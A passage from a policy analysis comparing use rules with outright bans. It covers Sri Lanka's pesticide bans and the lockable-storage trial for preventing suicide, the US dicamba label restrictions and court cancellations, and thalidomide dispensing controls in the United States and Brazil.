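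The case for restricting products is that the toxicity of what is within reach greatly affects whether someone survives a suicidal crisis, and those who survive usually do not later die by suicide. Many of the people in the Uda Walawe study had acted soon after a family quarrel, a failed harvest or the end of a relationship. Rubbo, Tu and colleagues (2025) note in *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* that such acts in poorer countries are often impulsive, with little or no intention to die, and that fewer than 5 percent of people who harm themselves later die by suicide.

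The safe-use approach thus failed in two ways. Poisoning at work continued because the conditions for use were unrealistic and people did not follow them. Most of the deaths continued because the conditions did not address them.

### The trial of locked storage

One condition, locked storage, did address deliberate poisoning. WHO, the pesticide industry and the International Association for Suicide Prevention all promoted it. In *Evaluation of acceptability and use of lockable storage devices for pesticides*, Hawton, Ratnayeke and colleagues (2009) gave lockable boxes to 400 farming households. Only 7 of the 396 households they interviewed had already been locking their pesticides away. Pilot projects like this one showed that farmers liked the boxes but were too small to show whether the boxes prevented poisoning.

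Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, ran a trial large enough to test whether lockable boxes reduce poisonings. They divided part of rural Anuradhapura district into 180 clusters of households, with about 224,000 residents, and randomly chose 90 clusters to receive boxes, which the team had spent four years developing with local communities. The team handed out 20,457 boxes, checked two weeks later that households had installed them, and then left nearly all the households alone for three years. Researchers who did not know which clusters had boxes counted poisonings from hospital, police and coroners' records.

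| Over three years, people aged 14 and over | Villages with boxes | Villages without |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide self-poisonings | 611 | 641 |
| Rate per 100,000 people per year | 293 | 318 |
| Deaths from pesticide self-poisoning | 47 | 38 |
| Suicides by any method | 82 | 67 |

The rate of pesticide self-poisoning was 7 percent lower in the villages with boxes, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval from 20 percent lower to 8 percent higher). The higher number of deaths in those villages could also be due to chance. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

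The boxes seem to have failed mainly because locked storage was insufficient, rather than because people stopped locking them. After three years, 53 percent of surveyed households in the villages with boxes were locking pesticides away sometimes or always, compared with 5 percent in the villages without boxes. Only 61 percent of households in the villages with boxes were storing any pesticides by then, so about 87 percent of those storing them were locking them away at least some of the time. The boxes also had no clearer effect in the first year than in the third. However, "sometimes" could cover a good deal of non-compliance.

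Locked boxes may achieve so little because family members know where the key is, and because people can still buy pesticides from a shop. In an earlier Sri Lankan survey of suicides, described in the workshop proceedings, only 29 percent of the people who died had used a pesticide that was already in the house. Restrictions on sale might help prevent the other deaths. Researchers were testing restrictions by shopkeepers in 2020, but there was not yet evidence on whether they worked.

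### Bans at the border

Sri Lanka imports all its pesticides, so the government could remove a product from the whole country by refusing import permits. Conditions on use, by contrast, had to reach millions of farmers and their families. *Policymaking 'under the radar'* (Pearson, Zwi and colleagues, 2013) draws on documents and 14 interviews to reconstruct how the government used this power over imports. A scientifically qualified registrar ran the system, advised by a committee of officials from agriculture, health, labour and environment. Doctors treating poisoned patients had good contacts with agricultural scientists, and decisions stayed technical enough to escape political interference.

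| Period | Products banned | Main official reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Parathion and several others | Environment | Other class I products stayed on sale, and suicides kept rising |
| 1995 | The last class I organophosphates | Acute toxicity | Farmers switched to endosulfan, which also caused many deaths |
| 1997–1998 | Endosulfan | Groundwater pollution and suicide | Farmers moved to less toxic insecticides |
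| 2008–2011 | Dimethoate, fenthion and paraquat | Suicide | A much smaller share of poisoned patients died |
| 2013–2016 | Four less toxic products | Reasons unrelated to acute poisoning | The share who died rose again |

The bans of 2008 to 2011 were the only ones for which preventing suicide was the sole official reason. The government had removed earlier products partly for environmental reasons or because international agencies were concerned about chemical safety. The failure of safe-use training strengthened the case for the later bans, but the series as a whole was not a response to it.

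The bans of 2008 to 2011 relied on hospital data showing that three pesticides accounted for most of the pesticide deaths. The government cut the import quota for each by a third a year, which gave farmers and dealers time to change. Compliance seems to have been good. *Case fatality of agricultural pesticides after self-poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Buckley, Fahim and colleagues, 2021) followed 34,902 patients at nine hospitals and found only 59 poisonings with banned products in 18 years.

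### Did the bans reduce suicide?

The national suicide rate fell from 47 per 100,000 in 1995 to 24 in 2005. *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning* (Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues, 2008) reports that in one province, deaths from pesticide poisoning fell after the bans of the 1990s, but the number of poisonings reaching hospital did not. If falling unemployment or better mental health had been the main cause, fewer people should have poisoned themselves. The bans better explain why more of them survived.

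*Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) examined the later bans, using police data to compare suicides from 2011 to 2015 with the number expected from the trend of the previous ten years. The pesticide suicide rate halved between 2011 and 2015, from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected (95 percent confidence interval 574 to 1,389).

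Some people probably turned to other methods. Knipe and colleagues describe the increase as small, because the rate of suicide by other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1 per 100,000. But that rate had been falling before the bans, so there were more of these deaths in 2015 than the trend predicted. The excess is 394 in the paper's main table but 645 in its text. Suicides by all methods were 495 below the expected number (191 to 828), which fits the table better. Other methods may therefore have offset two-fifths or more of the reduction in pesticide deaths, though the bans still appear to have saved hundreds of lives that year.

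This kind of analysis assumes the old trend would have continued, but many other things were changing in Sri Lanka. Unemployment fell throughout the period, but too gradually to explain a sudden drop. Alcohol consumption rose, which should have increased suicides. Farmers used less pesticide from 2010, but use recovered somewhat in 2013 while pesticide suicides continued to fall. China's suicide rate was also declining, and researchers there credited urbanisation and better education. Knipe and colleagues warn that data from a single country can't settle the question.

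Hospital care improved a little, but most of the fall in the death rate among poisoned patients came from the disappearance of the most toxic products. Using patient records, Buckley and colleagues found that overall case fatality, the share of patients who died, fell from 10.5 percent in 2002–2006 to 3.7 percent in 2013–2019. It fell only modestly for pesticides that the government had not banned. If better treatment had caused most of the decline, case fatality should have fallen about as much for those pesticides as for pesticides overall.

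*Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result using records of 79,780 patients who had taken any kind of poison. It compared the years before 2008 with those after 2011 and estimated that the bans cut the case fatality of pesticide poisoning by 67 percent. The share of self-poisonings involving pesticides also fell from 45.5 to 27.5 percent, as patients increasingly took other substances that were less often fatal. The study had no control group, because the bans applied everywhere at once, and the number of participating hospitals varied over time.

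National hospital statistics cover more people in less detail. Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues (2025), in *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka*, found that admissions for pesticide poisoning rose until 2012 and then fell by 58.5 percent by 2017. Case fatality had already halved between 2008 and 2012, so the bans made poisonings less deadly before they became less common. Hospital deaths from other poisons did not rise to replace deaths from pesticides.

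But hospital records miss deaths that happen elsewhere, including most suicides by other means. Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues note that the suicide rate among Sri Lankan men has been rising since 2016, largely because of hanging. Substitution may therefore have increased after the period Knipe and colleagues studied. The rise could also have separate causes, and nobody has yet analysed the later police data closely enough to tell.

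The best-known estimate of the bans' effect is that they helped to cut the suicide rate by 70 percent between 1995 and 2015 and saved 93,000 lives. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* (Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues, 2020) attributes this estimate to Knipe and colleagues and credits pesticide regulation with most of the decline. The 70 percent fall matches police data, which show a rate of 14.3 per 100,000 in 2015. The number of lives saved is less certain. It averages 4,650 a year, more than half of the roughly 8,600 suicides in 1995, so it seems to rest on the assumption that the rate would have stayed near its peak for twenty years without the bans. The rate had more than doubled in the eighteen years before 1995, and part of that rise might have reversed anyway.

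A small group of researchers produced most of this evidence. Michael Eddleston, who argued in 2002 for restricting the most toxic pesticides, co-wrote the storage trial and nearly all the studies of the bans. But the storage trial was randomised, and several of the findings on the bans don't fit a simple case for banning pesticides.

### South Korea's paraquat ban

South Korea is a useful check because it is much richer than Sri Lanka and banned a single weedkiller, paraquat, over a short period. Paraquat caused 61 percent of deaths from pesticide poisoning there. The government cancelled its registration in November 2011 and banned its sale in October 2012.

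Rubbo, Tu and colleagues describe two studies of the ban's effect. The first found a 39 percent lower risk of pesticide suicide after the ban, adjusted for social and demographic differences. In the second, the rate fell by about 28 percent a year from 2011 to 2014, but the link with the ban became marginal after adjustment for pesticide sales, the share of people in farming, unemployment, divorce and economic crises. It also found a steep drop in rural areas and no change in the existing urban trend. A national recovery in employment or mental health should have affected cities too, so this difference is evidence that the ban caused the drop.

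South Koreans do not seem to have switched to other methods on a large scale. Lim and colleagues calculated that suicides by other methods fell by about 7 percent there after the ban. In Sri Lanka, they found no change in suicides by other methods, a more favourable result than the comparison with the earlier trend suggests.

Results elsewhere are mostly similar but less certain. Rubbo, Tu and colleagues reviewed nine studies from Asia. Pesticide suicides fell in all of them, but only one study had a low risk of bias on every criterion. In the Indian state of Kerala, pesticide suicides fell by 48 percent after regional bans, but suicides overall rose by 3 percent.

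### Crop yields and substitutes

Some agronomists and pesticide companies had warned that bans would reduce harvests or raise food prices. Manuweera and colleagues checked this for the bans of the 1990s by comparing yields from 1980 to 2005 in Sri Lanka, India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. They also looked at rice and 13 vegetable crops within Sri Lanka. Sri Lanka's yields did not drop after the bans, and they varied from year to year no more than the other countries' yields did. The cost of growing rice did not jump either.

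This was a serious test, because two of the banned insecticides had made up 60 to 75 percent of the country's organophosphate imports. Farmers coped because officials had made sure an affordable alternative was available for each crop and pest. The banned products were also no cheaper than the alternatives. Manuweera, the country's registrar of pesticides, had an interest in the result. The study could not have detected a small loss, but it makes a large one unlikely.

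Substitutes can also make a ban harmful. Between 2013 and 2016 the government banned four pesticides of relatively low acute toxicity because of other health concerns. Noghrehchi and colleagues found that self-poisoning did not become less common afterwards, and that the case fatality of pesticide poisoning was roughly twice what they would have expected without the bans. Case fatality still stayed well below its level before 2008.

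After the government took a widely used insecticide off sale, farmers appear to have replaced it with more toxic products. Weerasinghe and colleagues examined 337 suicides in rural Anuradhapura between 2011 and 2016. Pesticides caused 193 of them, and the researchers could identify the product in 105. Two replacement insecticides accounted for 56 percent of those 105, compared with 7 percent of pesticide suicides in an earlier hospital study. The two samples are not strictly comparable, but the change is large. The researchers think suicides would have fallen faster if the government had left the less toxic insecticide on sale.

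### The ban of 2021

In spring 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa's government banned imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, with the stated aim of making Sri Lanka's farming entirely organic. Many critics thought the real purpose was to save scarce foreign currency, which had also been the reason for the country's first restrictions on pesticide imports in 1964.

The government could impose the ban quickly because it controlled the same chokepoint as before. But it gave farmers no phase-out period, and there was far too little organic fertiliser to replace what they had been using. Farmers protested, and the government lifted the ban in November, about half a year after it began. The next main rice harvest was much smaller than usual.

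The loss of fertiliser probably did more damage than the loss of pesticides. Manuweera and colleagues noted in 2008 that Sri Lanka's rice yields depend mainly on water, soil nutrients and the variety of rice, and much less on pests. The earlier bans removed a few products at a time and farmers could buy alternatives, but in 2021 the government banned those as well.

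## Dicamba and the limits of label instructions

Much of Sri Lanka's safe-use training was advice, but in the United States the instructions on a pesticide's label are legally binding. A company may sell a pesticide only after EPA registers it, and the registration is a licence whose conditions appear on the label. EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* states, "The label is the law." People who break the conditions face civil fines, and those who do so knowingly can face prosecution.

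Dicamba is a weedkiller that American farmers have used for more than fifty years. It imitates a plant hormone, which makes broadleaf plants grow abnormally and die. Corn and wheat tolerate it, but it can damage or kill ordinary soybeans, grapes, fruit trees and oaks. It also moves easily off the field. Wind can carry droplets away during spraying. In a temperature inversion, when warm air traps cooler air near the ground, the vapour can hang in a concentrated cloud until a light breeze carries it onto neighbouring land. Dicamba can evaporate from leaves and soil hours or days after spraying, especially in hot weather, and it sometimes travels a mile or more. Farmers therefore used it mostly before planting.

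That changed because many weeds became resistant to glyphosate, the main ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. One of them, Palmer amaranth, can grow 3 inches a day. Monsanto genetically modified soybeans and cotton to tolerate dicamba, so farmers could spray it over a growing crop and kill only the weeds. This moved spraying into the summer, when dicamba evaporates faster and neighbours' plants are in leaf. Monsanto, DuPont and BASF developed versions that evaporate less. But Monsanto began selling the seed for the 2016 season, before EPA had approved any of the new versions for spraying over these crops, and some farmers illegally used older versions. That year an argument over dicamba damage ended in the fatal shooting of an Arkansas farmer.

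### Stricter labels

EPA approved the new sprays in late 2016 for two years. It expected the conditions "to eliminate any offsite exposures", and the approvals would lapse unless EPA found that damage was staying below unacceptable levels. Over the next four years, it tightened the label three times.

The conditions for 2017 to 2020 and the national figures for 2017 and 2018 come from *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the approvals. The 2021 conditions come from *Status of Over-the-Top Dicamba* (Tindall, Becker and colleagues, 2021), a memo by EPA scientists, and the national figures for that year come from Claims Journal's *EPA Reviews Bayer Herbicide Blamed For Widespread US Crop Damage* (2021). The Indiana complaints and the national entry for 2019 come from *2021 Drift Data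 Review & Dicamba Update* (Scott, 2022), a presentation by the state's pesticide administrator.

| Season | Main conditions added | Damage reported nationally | Dicamba complaints in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Wind up to 15 mph; no spraying in an inversion or if rain is due within 24 hours; 110-foot downwind buffer | 2,708 complaints; 3.6 million acres of soybeans | 134 (5 in 2016) |
| 2018 | Wind of 3 to 10 mph; daylight only; certified applicators or people they supervise; training and record-keeping | About 1,400 complaints; 1.1 million acres in 18 states by mid-July | 158 |
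| 2019 and 2020 | No spraying until an hour after sunrise or in the two hours before sunset; none later than 45 days after planting soybeans or 60 days after planting cotton; certified applicators only | No significant improvement in most states in 2019 | 197, then 83 |
| 2021 | No spraying after 30 June on soybeans or 30 July on cotton; an additive to reduce evaporation; wider buffers | About 3,500 reports to EPA; more than 1 million acres of soybeans | 66 |

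Damage rose sharply after the original approval. In 16 states, complaints about drift from all weedkillers averaged just under 1,000 a year from 2013 to 2015 and passed 3,000 in 2017. A senior EPA official told a meeting that "2018 cannot look like 2017".

The 2018 label probably did less to reduce dicamba complaints than the national total suggests. Complaints fell by almost half, even though farmers planted 56 million acres of tolerant crops, up from 27 million, but roughly three-quarters of the fall came from Arkansas and Minnesota, which had added rules of their own. Arkansas banned over-the-top spraying from mid-April to the end of October, and complaints fell from 986 to 200. Minnesota banned it after 20 June and on days above 85°F, and complaints fell from 250 to 29. In Illinois, which added nothing to the federal label, complaints rose from 245 to 330.

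Indiana's dicamba complaints fell by more than half in 2020, when the state introduced its own 20 June cut-off and the federal conditions stayed the same. A date is easier to check than the wind speed on a past afternoon, and an early one also keeps spraying out of the hottest weeks. But Scott notes that complaints did not fall in every state that set this cut-off. Nationally, EPA reported "little change" in the number, severity or geographic extent of incidents after the 2021 season, despite the later federal cut-off.

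Complaints are a poor measure of damage, however. Tindall and colleagues cite an estimate that the EPA heard of only one incident for every 25 that farmers described in a government survey. In another survey, only 6 percent of Midwestern growers of fruit, vegetables and other specialty crops reported weedkiller damage every time they found it. The most common reason for not reporting was fear of upsetting neighbours. Other farmers stopped reporting because officials seemed unable to enforce the label. Some planted dicamba-tolerant soybeans purely for protection, so they had no soybean damage to report. Complaints could therefore fall because farmers had stopped reporting damage or had changed their seed.

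### One day's spraying

Each condition on the label is reasonable on its own, but meeting them all at once is difficult, as a hypothetical day in mid-June under the 2019 label shows. The sun rises at 6:15 a.m. and sets at 9:15 p.m. The air is calm until 9 a.m., when a 5 mph breeze begins. The wind blows at 12 mph from 1 p.m. until 5:15 p.m., then drops back to 5 mph but turns towards a neighbour's ordinary soybeans. Forecasters expect heavy rain at 11 a.m. the next day.

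| Condition | Times still legal | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 6:15 a.m. to 9:15 p.m. | 15 |
| An hour after sunrise to two hours before sunset | 7:15 a.m. to 7:15 p.m. | 12 |
| Wind of 3 to 10 mph | 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. and 5:15 to 7:15 p.m. | 6 |
| No wind towards sensitive crops | 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. | 4 |
| No heavy rain expected within 24 hours | 9 to 11 a.m. | 2 |

Inversions usually clear within an hour of sunrise, according to DTN's *Dicamba Details* (2018), so the ban on spraying during them rules out no more hours on this day. In the two hours left, the farmer must also keep the nozzles within 24 inches of the crop or weeds, drive no faster than 15 mph and leave the downwind edge of the field unsprayed.

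Bill Johnson and Joe Ikley, weed scientists at Purdue University, used real Indiana weather to count the hours when farmers could legally spray dicamba. Under the original label, June 2017 had 334 such hours, or 46 percent of the month (Unglesbee 2017, *Dicamba Questions*). Under the 2018 label, the same month would have had only 44 (Unglesbee 2018, *Plan B for Dicamba*). The two counts may not treat every condition the same way, but the difference is very large.

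In June 2018, Johnson and Ikley found 47 hours when dicamba could be sprayed legally, spread over ten days. One day had eleven hours, another had eight, and the rest had between one and six. On the other twenty days, nobody could spray legally. They counted only rain that actually fell, so a farmer who also held off for forecast rain that never came had even less time. During a week of waiting, Palmer amaranth can grow as much as 21 inches, and the farmer has a week less before the cut-off date.

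Under the label, farmers could never legally spray some fields. Brian Major, a grain farmer in Kentucky, described one with sensitive crops on every side. The label forbade spraying when the wind blew towards such crops, and it also forbade spraying in still air. Major told EPA that some local farmers regarded fines as "the cost of doing business".

Direct evidence on compliance is mixed. In a 2018 survey by an Illinois trade association, about 66 percent of respondents said their operators had been able to follow the label effectively, 28 percent said most of the time, and 6 percent said they had not. The respondents were commercial applicators reporting on their own businesses, so actual compliance was probably worse. Purdue Extension's *Dicamba Use in Soybean* lists missing buffers as a frequent violation that year. The Office of Indiana State Chemist said the label directions were extremely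 challenging to follow completely, even for a trained applicator.

### Misuse and evaporation

Manufacturers mostly blamed other products and the people using them. After reviewing hundreds of calls about damage, Monsanto identified only eight incidents that evaporation of its new spray could possibly have caused. It suspected that older dicamba products had drifted from nearby cornfields, and that publicity had led farmers to notice damage they had previously missed. The appeals court found this unconvincing. Farmers had sprayed dicamba on corn for decades with few complaints, and their use of it on corn had been falling before complaints soared.

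Some misuse did occur. Tindall and colleagues report survey data suggesting that farmers sprayed unapproved dicamba products on about 5 percent of tolerant soybean acreage in 2020, and several states found spraying after the cut-off dates. Officials rarely catch anyone using the wrong product unless they see it happen. Arkansas had 30 investigators, who in 2021 were still closing cases from 2017 to 2019. EPA staff thought that approving the new sprays might reduce misuse of the old ones. In 2016, some farmers who had tolerant seed but no legal spray used an illegal one, which supports that view.

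But damage also occurred where investigators found no violation. Officials in many states thought that evaporation after spraying caused most incidents. If they were right, careful users could still harm their neighbours. Indiana had restricted the older products and set an early cut-off, yet EPA received reports of more than 130 incidents there in 2021. Scott doubted that farmers in the state were using the older products on tolerant crops. This doesn't prove that users complied, because an investigator who arrives days later cannot measure the wind at the time of spraying. Field trials are better evidence. EPA concluded from university trials in 2018 that even the new versions could evaporate, drift and visibly injure plants.

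The dicamba label therefore seems to have failed both because some farmers did not follow it and because following it was not enough to prevent damage. Stricter conditions may reduce the damage from each legal application, but they leave fewer hours when spraying is legal and give farmers more reason to cheat. They may also concentrate the spraying, since everyone in a district has to use the same few hours.

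Growers had good reasons to want dicamba. Resistant weeds cost American agriculture an estimated $2 billion or more, according to court documents cited in DTN's *Court Vacates Dicamba Registrations* (2024). Cotton and soybean growers whose weeds resist several products have only three weedkillers left that work after the crop emerges, including dicamba. Another, 2,4-D, is about as effective but needs different seed, which farmers choose months ahead. But in 2018 EPA declined to find that dicamba protected yields better than other methods. Dicamba is also losing value as weeds adapt. In Tennessee, the full legal dose controlled only 40 to 60 percent of some Palmer amaranth.

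The neighbours were harmed and got none of these benefits. A Tennessee resort owner gave up on the garden that supplied the restaurant after losing it three times in one year. An Illinois homeowner whose century-old oaks were damaged asked not to be named for fear of reprisals.

### The 2020 ruling

Farming and environmental groups challenged EPA's 2018 decision to renew the approvals. On 3 June 2020 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled all three. The law required EPA to weigh the economic, social and environmental costs of the sprays against their benefits. The judges accepted that the sprays had benefits but held that EPA had understated how much farmers were spraying, how much damage had occurred and how much went unreported. They also held that EPA had ignored the pressure on farmers to buy tolerant seed and the harm to relations between neighbours.

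EPA had approved dicamba on the assumption that the label would keep it on the field, so the court reasoned that the approval was sound only if people followed the label. The label was forty pages long, and the evidence before EPA, including the Purdue count and letters from applicators, indicated that even conscientious users had found earlier versions "difficult if not impossible" to follow. EPA had then shortened the spraying day by three hours and added a deadline after planting, without considering whether these changes would lead to more violations.

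In the dicamba case, the court faulted EPA for choosing a milder rule without assessing whether people could obey it. In the 1991 asbestos case, a court had faulted the agency for choosing a ban without properly assessing milder rules. Neither court decided whether the product should be legal.

The judges acknowledged that farmers had already bought seed and spray for the season "through no fault of their own". EPA let them use what they had. Some people broke the terms of the cancellation too. EPA later imposed fines in Kansas over alleged use of the cancelled products and ordered a Minnesota distributor to stop selling one of them.

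### Re-approval and a second cancellation

The court had thought it very unlikely that EPA could adopt the same rule again. Less than five months later, on 27 October 2020, EPA approved over-the-top dicamba for five years, with the stricter conditions that applied from 2021. After reports from the 2021 season, EPA said it did not know whether farmers could use dicamba this way without unreasonable risk. It left the approvals in place but added restrictions in Iowa and Minnesota in 2022 and in four states, including Iowa again, in 2023.

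The second cancellation, on 6 February 2024, was on procedural grounds. EPA had not invited public comment before the 2020 approvals, although the law requires it for a new use. EPA argued that the use was not new because a fourth product, Tavium, was still approved. But it had approved Tavium in 2019 only because Tavium resembled the products whose approvals the appeals court later cancelled. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona held in *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) that Tavium's approval could not make this an established use.

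Over-the-top dicamba had no approval for the 2024 and 2025 seasons, according to the National Agricultural Law Center, although an order by EPA (2024) covered existing stocks. The tolerant seed stayed legal, as did other uses of dicamba. The manufacturers applied again, and EPA proposed a new approval in summer 2025. This time it took public comments. It also consulted Bayer, which had bought Monsanto. *Documents* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that had sued, describes records showing that EPA presented Bayer with several levels of restriction. Bayer's choices in May 2025 closely resembled the final rules.

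EPA approved three dicamba products on 6 February 2026. As of December 2026, EPA lists over-the-top spraying as legal on cotton and soybeans for the 2026 and 2027 seasons only. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued for Records Detailing Role of Former Industry Lobbyists* (2026), published in September, mentioned only the court defeats of 2020 and 2024.

The new label halves the maximum annual dose to 1 pound per acre and doubles the amount of the additive that limits evaporation. It requires a downwind buffer of 240 feet, which farmers can reduce by taking other precautions, such as using hooded sprayers. They may not spray if the temperature will reach 95°F, and between 85°F and 95°F they may treat only half of their unsprayed acres and must wait two days before treating the rest. They must also train every year, record every application and use conservation practices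 that limit runoff. They may not spray within 48 hours of expected rain, which would eliminate the two legal hours in the example above.

The National Cotton Council welcomed the EPA's reapproval of dicamba but asked for conditions that are "workable in the field" (Cotton Grower, *EPA Announces Reapproval of Dicamba Products*). In July, Bauer reported that the new rules might not stop the drift (*A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees*, 2026).

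EPA found no unreasonable risk from dicamba "when applied according to label directions". That finding depends on people following the label, so it leaves open the problem the appeals court raised in 2020. For an unconditional approval, the legal test concerns the effects of "widespread and commonly recognized practice", which may be quite different from what the label directs.

Dicamba shows that a use rule can fail repeatedly without leading to a lasting ban. Courts cancelled the approvals twice, both times because of flaws in how EPA had reached its decision, so EPA could correct the flaws and approve the product again. Growers and manufacturers kept asking it to do so. EPA plans to review the evidence after the 2027 season and then continue, change or revoke the approval. It planned a similar review in 2016, then renewed the approvals after two seasons of widespread damage.

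## Thalidomide and submarine warfare, two cases with other outcomes

In each case so far, a ban replaced a use rule, at least for a time. The next two cases ended differently. The sedative thalidomide returned to legal use after being withdrawn, and the rules for submarines gave way to unrestricted attacks.

### Thalidomide's withdrawal and return

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in the late 1950s, after limited animal tests found no serious harm even at high doses. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* (De Jesus, Santana and Leite, 2020) describes company leaflets that recommended the drug for conditions including anxiety, tuberculosis and premature ejaculation, and for use by pregnant women.

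Women who took thalidomide early in pregnancy had babies with shortened or missing arms and legs, and often with damaged hearts, eyes or ears. In late 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, suggested that the drug was the cause. Grünenthal withdrew it in Germany that year, and it had left the market in several other countries by the end of 1962. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* (Vianna, Lopez-Camelo and colleagues, 2011) puts the number of affected children at about 10,000, but the number of pregnancies that ended in miscarriage is unknown.

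In 1965 the doctor Jacob Sheskin reported giving thalidomide to a leprosy patient as a sedative and seeing the patient's skin lesions clear up within three days. The patient had erythema nodosum leprosum, a painful inflammation that leprosy can cause. Doctors later found that thalidomide also worked against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The FDA had not approved thalidomide when the drug was on sale elsewhere, but approved it for the leprosy complication in July 1998.

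### The American control system

The approval came with a control system run by the manufacturer, Celgene. Everyone who prescribes, dispenses or takes thalidomide has to enrol, including men, whose partners could be exposed. For a woman who could become pregnant, the main steps are these:

1. Her doctor registers with the programme, explains the risk and enrols her.
2. She begins using two methods of contraception four weeks before treatment, and continues until four weeks after it ends.
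3. She takes two pregnancy tests before the first dose.
4. Her doctor prescribes at most four weeks' supply.
5. A registered pharmacy obtains an authorisation, which requires a negative test, and only then hands over the capsules.
6. She takes a test every week for the first month and every two to four weeks after that, the schedule given by Mahesri, Sarpatwari and colleagues. Each new supply needs a new prescription and authorisation.

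Farmers have to follow the instructions on a dicamba label after they have bought the spray, and an inspector then has to find out whether they did. With thalidomide, a pharmacist checks that the patient has met a condition before dispensing each month's supply, and can refuse it. A patient who misses a test gets no more capsules, so nobody has to catch or punish her.

*Thalidomide use in the US* reviews about 124,000 patients who enrolled between September 1998 and the end of 2004. About 6,000 of them were women who could become pregnant. Of these women, 72 had positive pregnancy tests, but 69 of the results were false. Two of the other three had become pregnant before receiving thalidomide. The third became pregnant during treatment, stopped taking the drug after a positive test, and miscarried.

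These figures come from the programme's own records, which could miss an early miscarriage or a pregnancy that a patient hid. Slone Epidemiology Center's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)* describes a separate survey that all patients had to take until July 2001. None of the 26,655 people surveyed reported a pregnancy, but only 6 percent of them, about 1,600, were women who could become pregnant. About 47 percent of the patients contacted joined a voluntary survey that followed. It also found no pregnancies among women who could have become pregnant, but people who ignore the rules may be less likely to answer.

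Two partners of male patients became pregnant in the first year. Pink Sheet's *Celgene Thalomid* reports that they conceived 35 and 65 days after the men had stopped treatment. The label required contraception for only one month after treatment, so neither couple had broken the rules.

The system also kept working despite a large change in what doctors used the drug for. American doctors may legally prescribe a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved, and between mid-2001 and the end of 2004, more than 88 percent of thalidomide use was for cancer, which the FDA did not approve as a use until 2006. Unlike the 1978 aerosol rule for CFCs, the thalidomide conditions applied to every prescription, whatever the disease, so they also covered new uses.

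OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FDA relaxed some requirements for thalidomide and two related drugs, telling their makers to allow home pregnancy tests in some situations and to drop some patient surveys. Women must still take the tests as often as before, and pharmacies still can't dispense the drugs to them without a confirmed negative result.

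### Brazil

Brazil suspended sales of thalidomide in 1962 but approved it for the leprosy complication in 1965. The country has many leprosy patients, with 26,875 new cases in 2017. It did not regulate the drug's use in detail until the late 1990s. De Jesus and colleagues cite a study of 33 affected Brazilians born after the original disaster. One was born in 1969, six in the 1970s, twenty in the 1980s and six in the 1990s.

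Since 2011 the Brazilian rules have been much like the American ones. A single public laboratory makes the drug and the health ministry buys all of it, so production is a chokepoint. Only a pharmacist at an accredited health centre may dispense it, with no more than a 30-day supply at a time, and women who could become pregnant must show that they are using contraception and have taken pregnancy tests.

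Control is much weaker where patients collect the drug. The rules required the ministry to create a national register of thalidomide patients, but de Jesus and colleagues found that it had not done so. Health centres may keep their records on paper. Between 2014 and 2016, officials found that some centres dispensing thalidomide had expired accreditation or none, although the number with none was falling. In a 2015 survey of primary health centres in general, only 43 percent had a responsible pharmacist and 53 percent had no computer.

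Some of the harm occurred after the drug had left the health centre:

- In 2005 a woman who did not know she was pregnant took tablets prescribed to her husband for leprosy, and her son was born with malformed arms and legs.
- In 2006 a 17-year-old who did not want her pregnancy took tablets prescribed to her mother for cancer. She had twin boys with malformations, one of whom died.
- A girl born in 2010 had malformed limbs. Her mother's treatment had stopped because she was not using contraception, but she took several tablets she still had at home.

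A dispenser can withhold only what is still on the shelf. Short supplies help because they leave fewer tablets in people's homes.

These births came before the 2011 rules. Officials have since received reports of five women who used thalidomide while pregnant, all between 2015 and 2018. That is a small number for a country that was buying nearly 5 million tablets a year, but without a patient register nobody can tell how many cases went unreported. Vianna and colleagues looked for the pattern of limb defects that thalidomide causes, though the pattern also has other causes. They found it in 1.92 of every 10,000 births in 1982–1999 and 3.10 in 2000–2008. The increase was no longer clear when they left out specialist hospitals, which receive difficult pregnancies from elsewhere. When they investigated cases in detail for a year, they found two babies whose defects suggested thalidomide, but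 both mothers denied taking it. In the regions with the most leprosy, many births take place outside hospitals, so this method would miss them.

Brazil's worse record probably has other causes besides looser control. Most American users were cancer patients, and only 5 percent of all users could become pregnant. Brazil gives most of its thalidomide to leprosy patients, many of whom live in poor areas with few health services. This use is also of doubtful benefit, because other drugs can treat the leprosy complication and the WHO does not recommend thalidomide for it.

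### Isotretinoin

Isotretinoin is a harder test of the American method, because it is a very effective treatment for severe acne and many of its users are young women. Taking it during pregnancy, even briefly, carries an extremely high risk of severe birth defects. The FDA approved it in 1982. Controls began with label warnings and grew stricter in stages. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* explains that the limited success of a programme called SMART led the FDA to ask for a more rigorous one.

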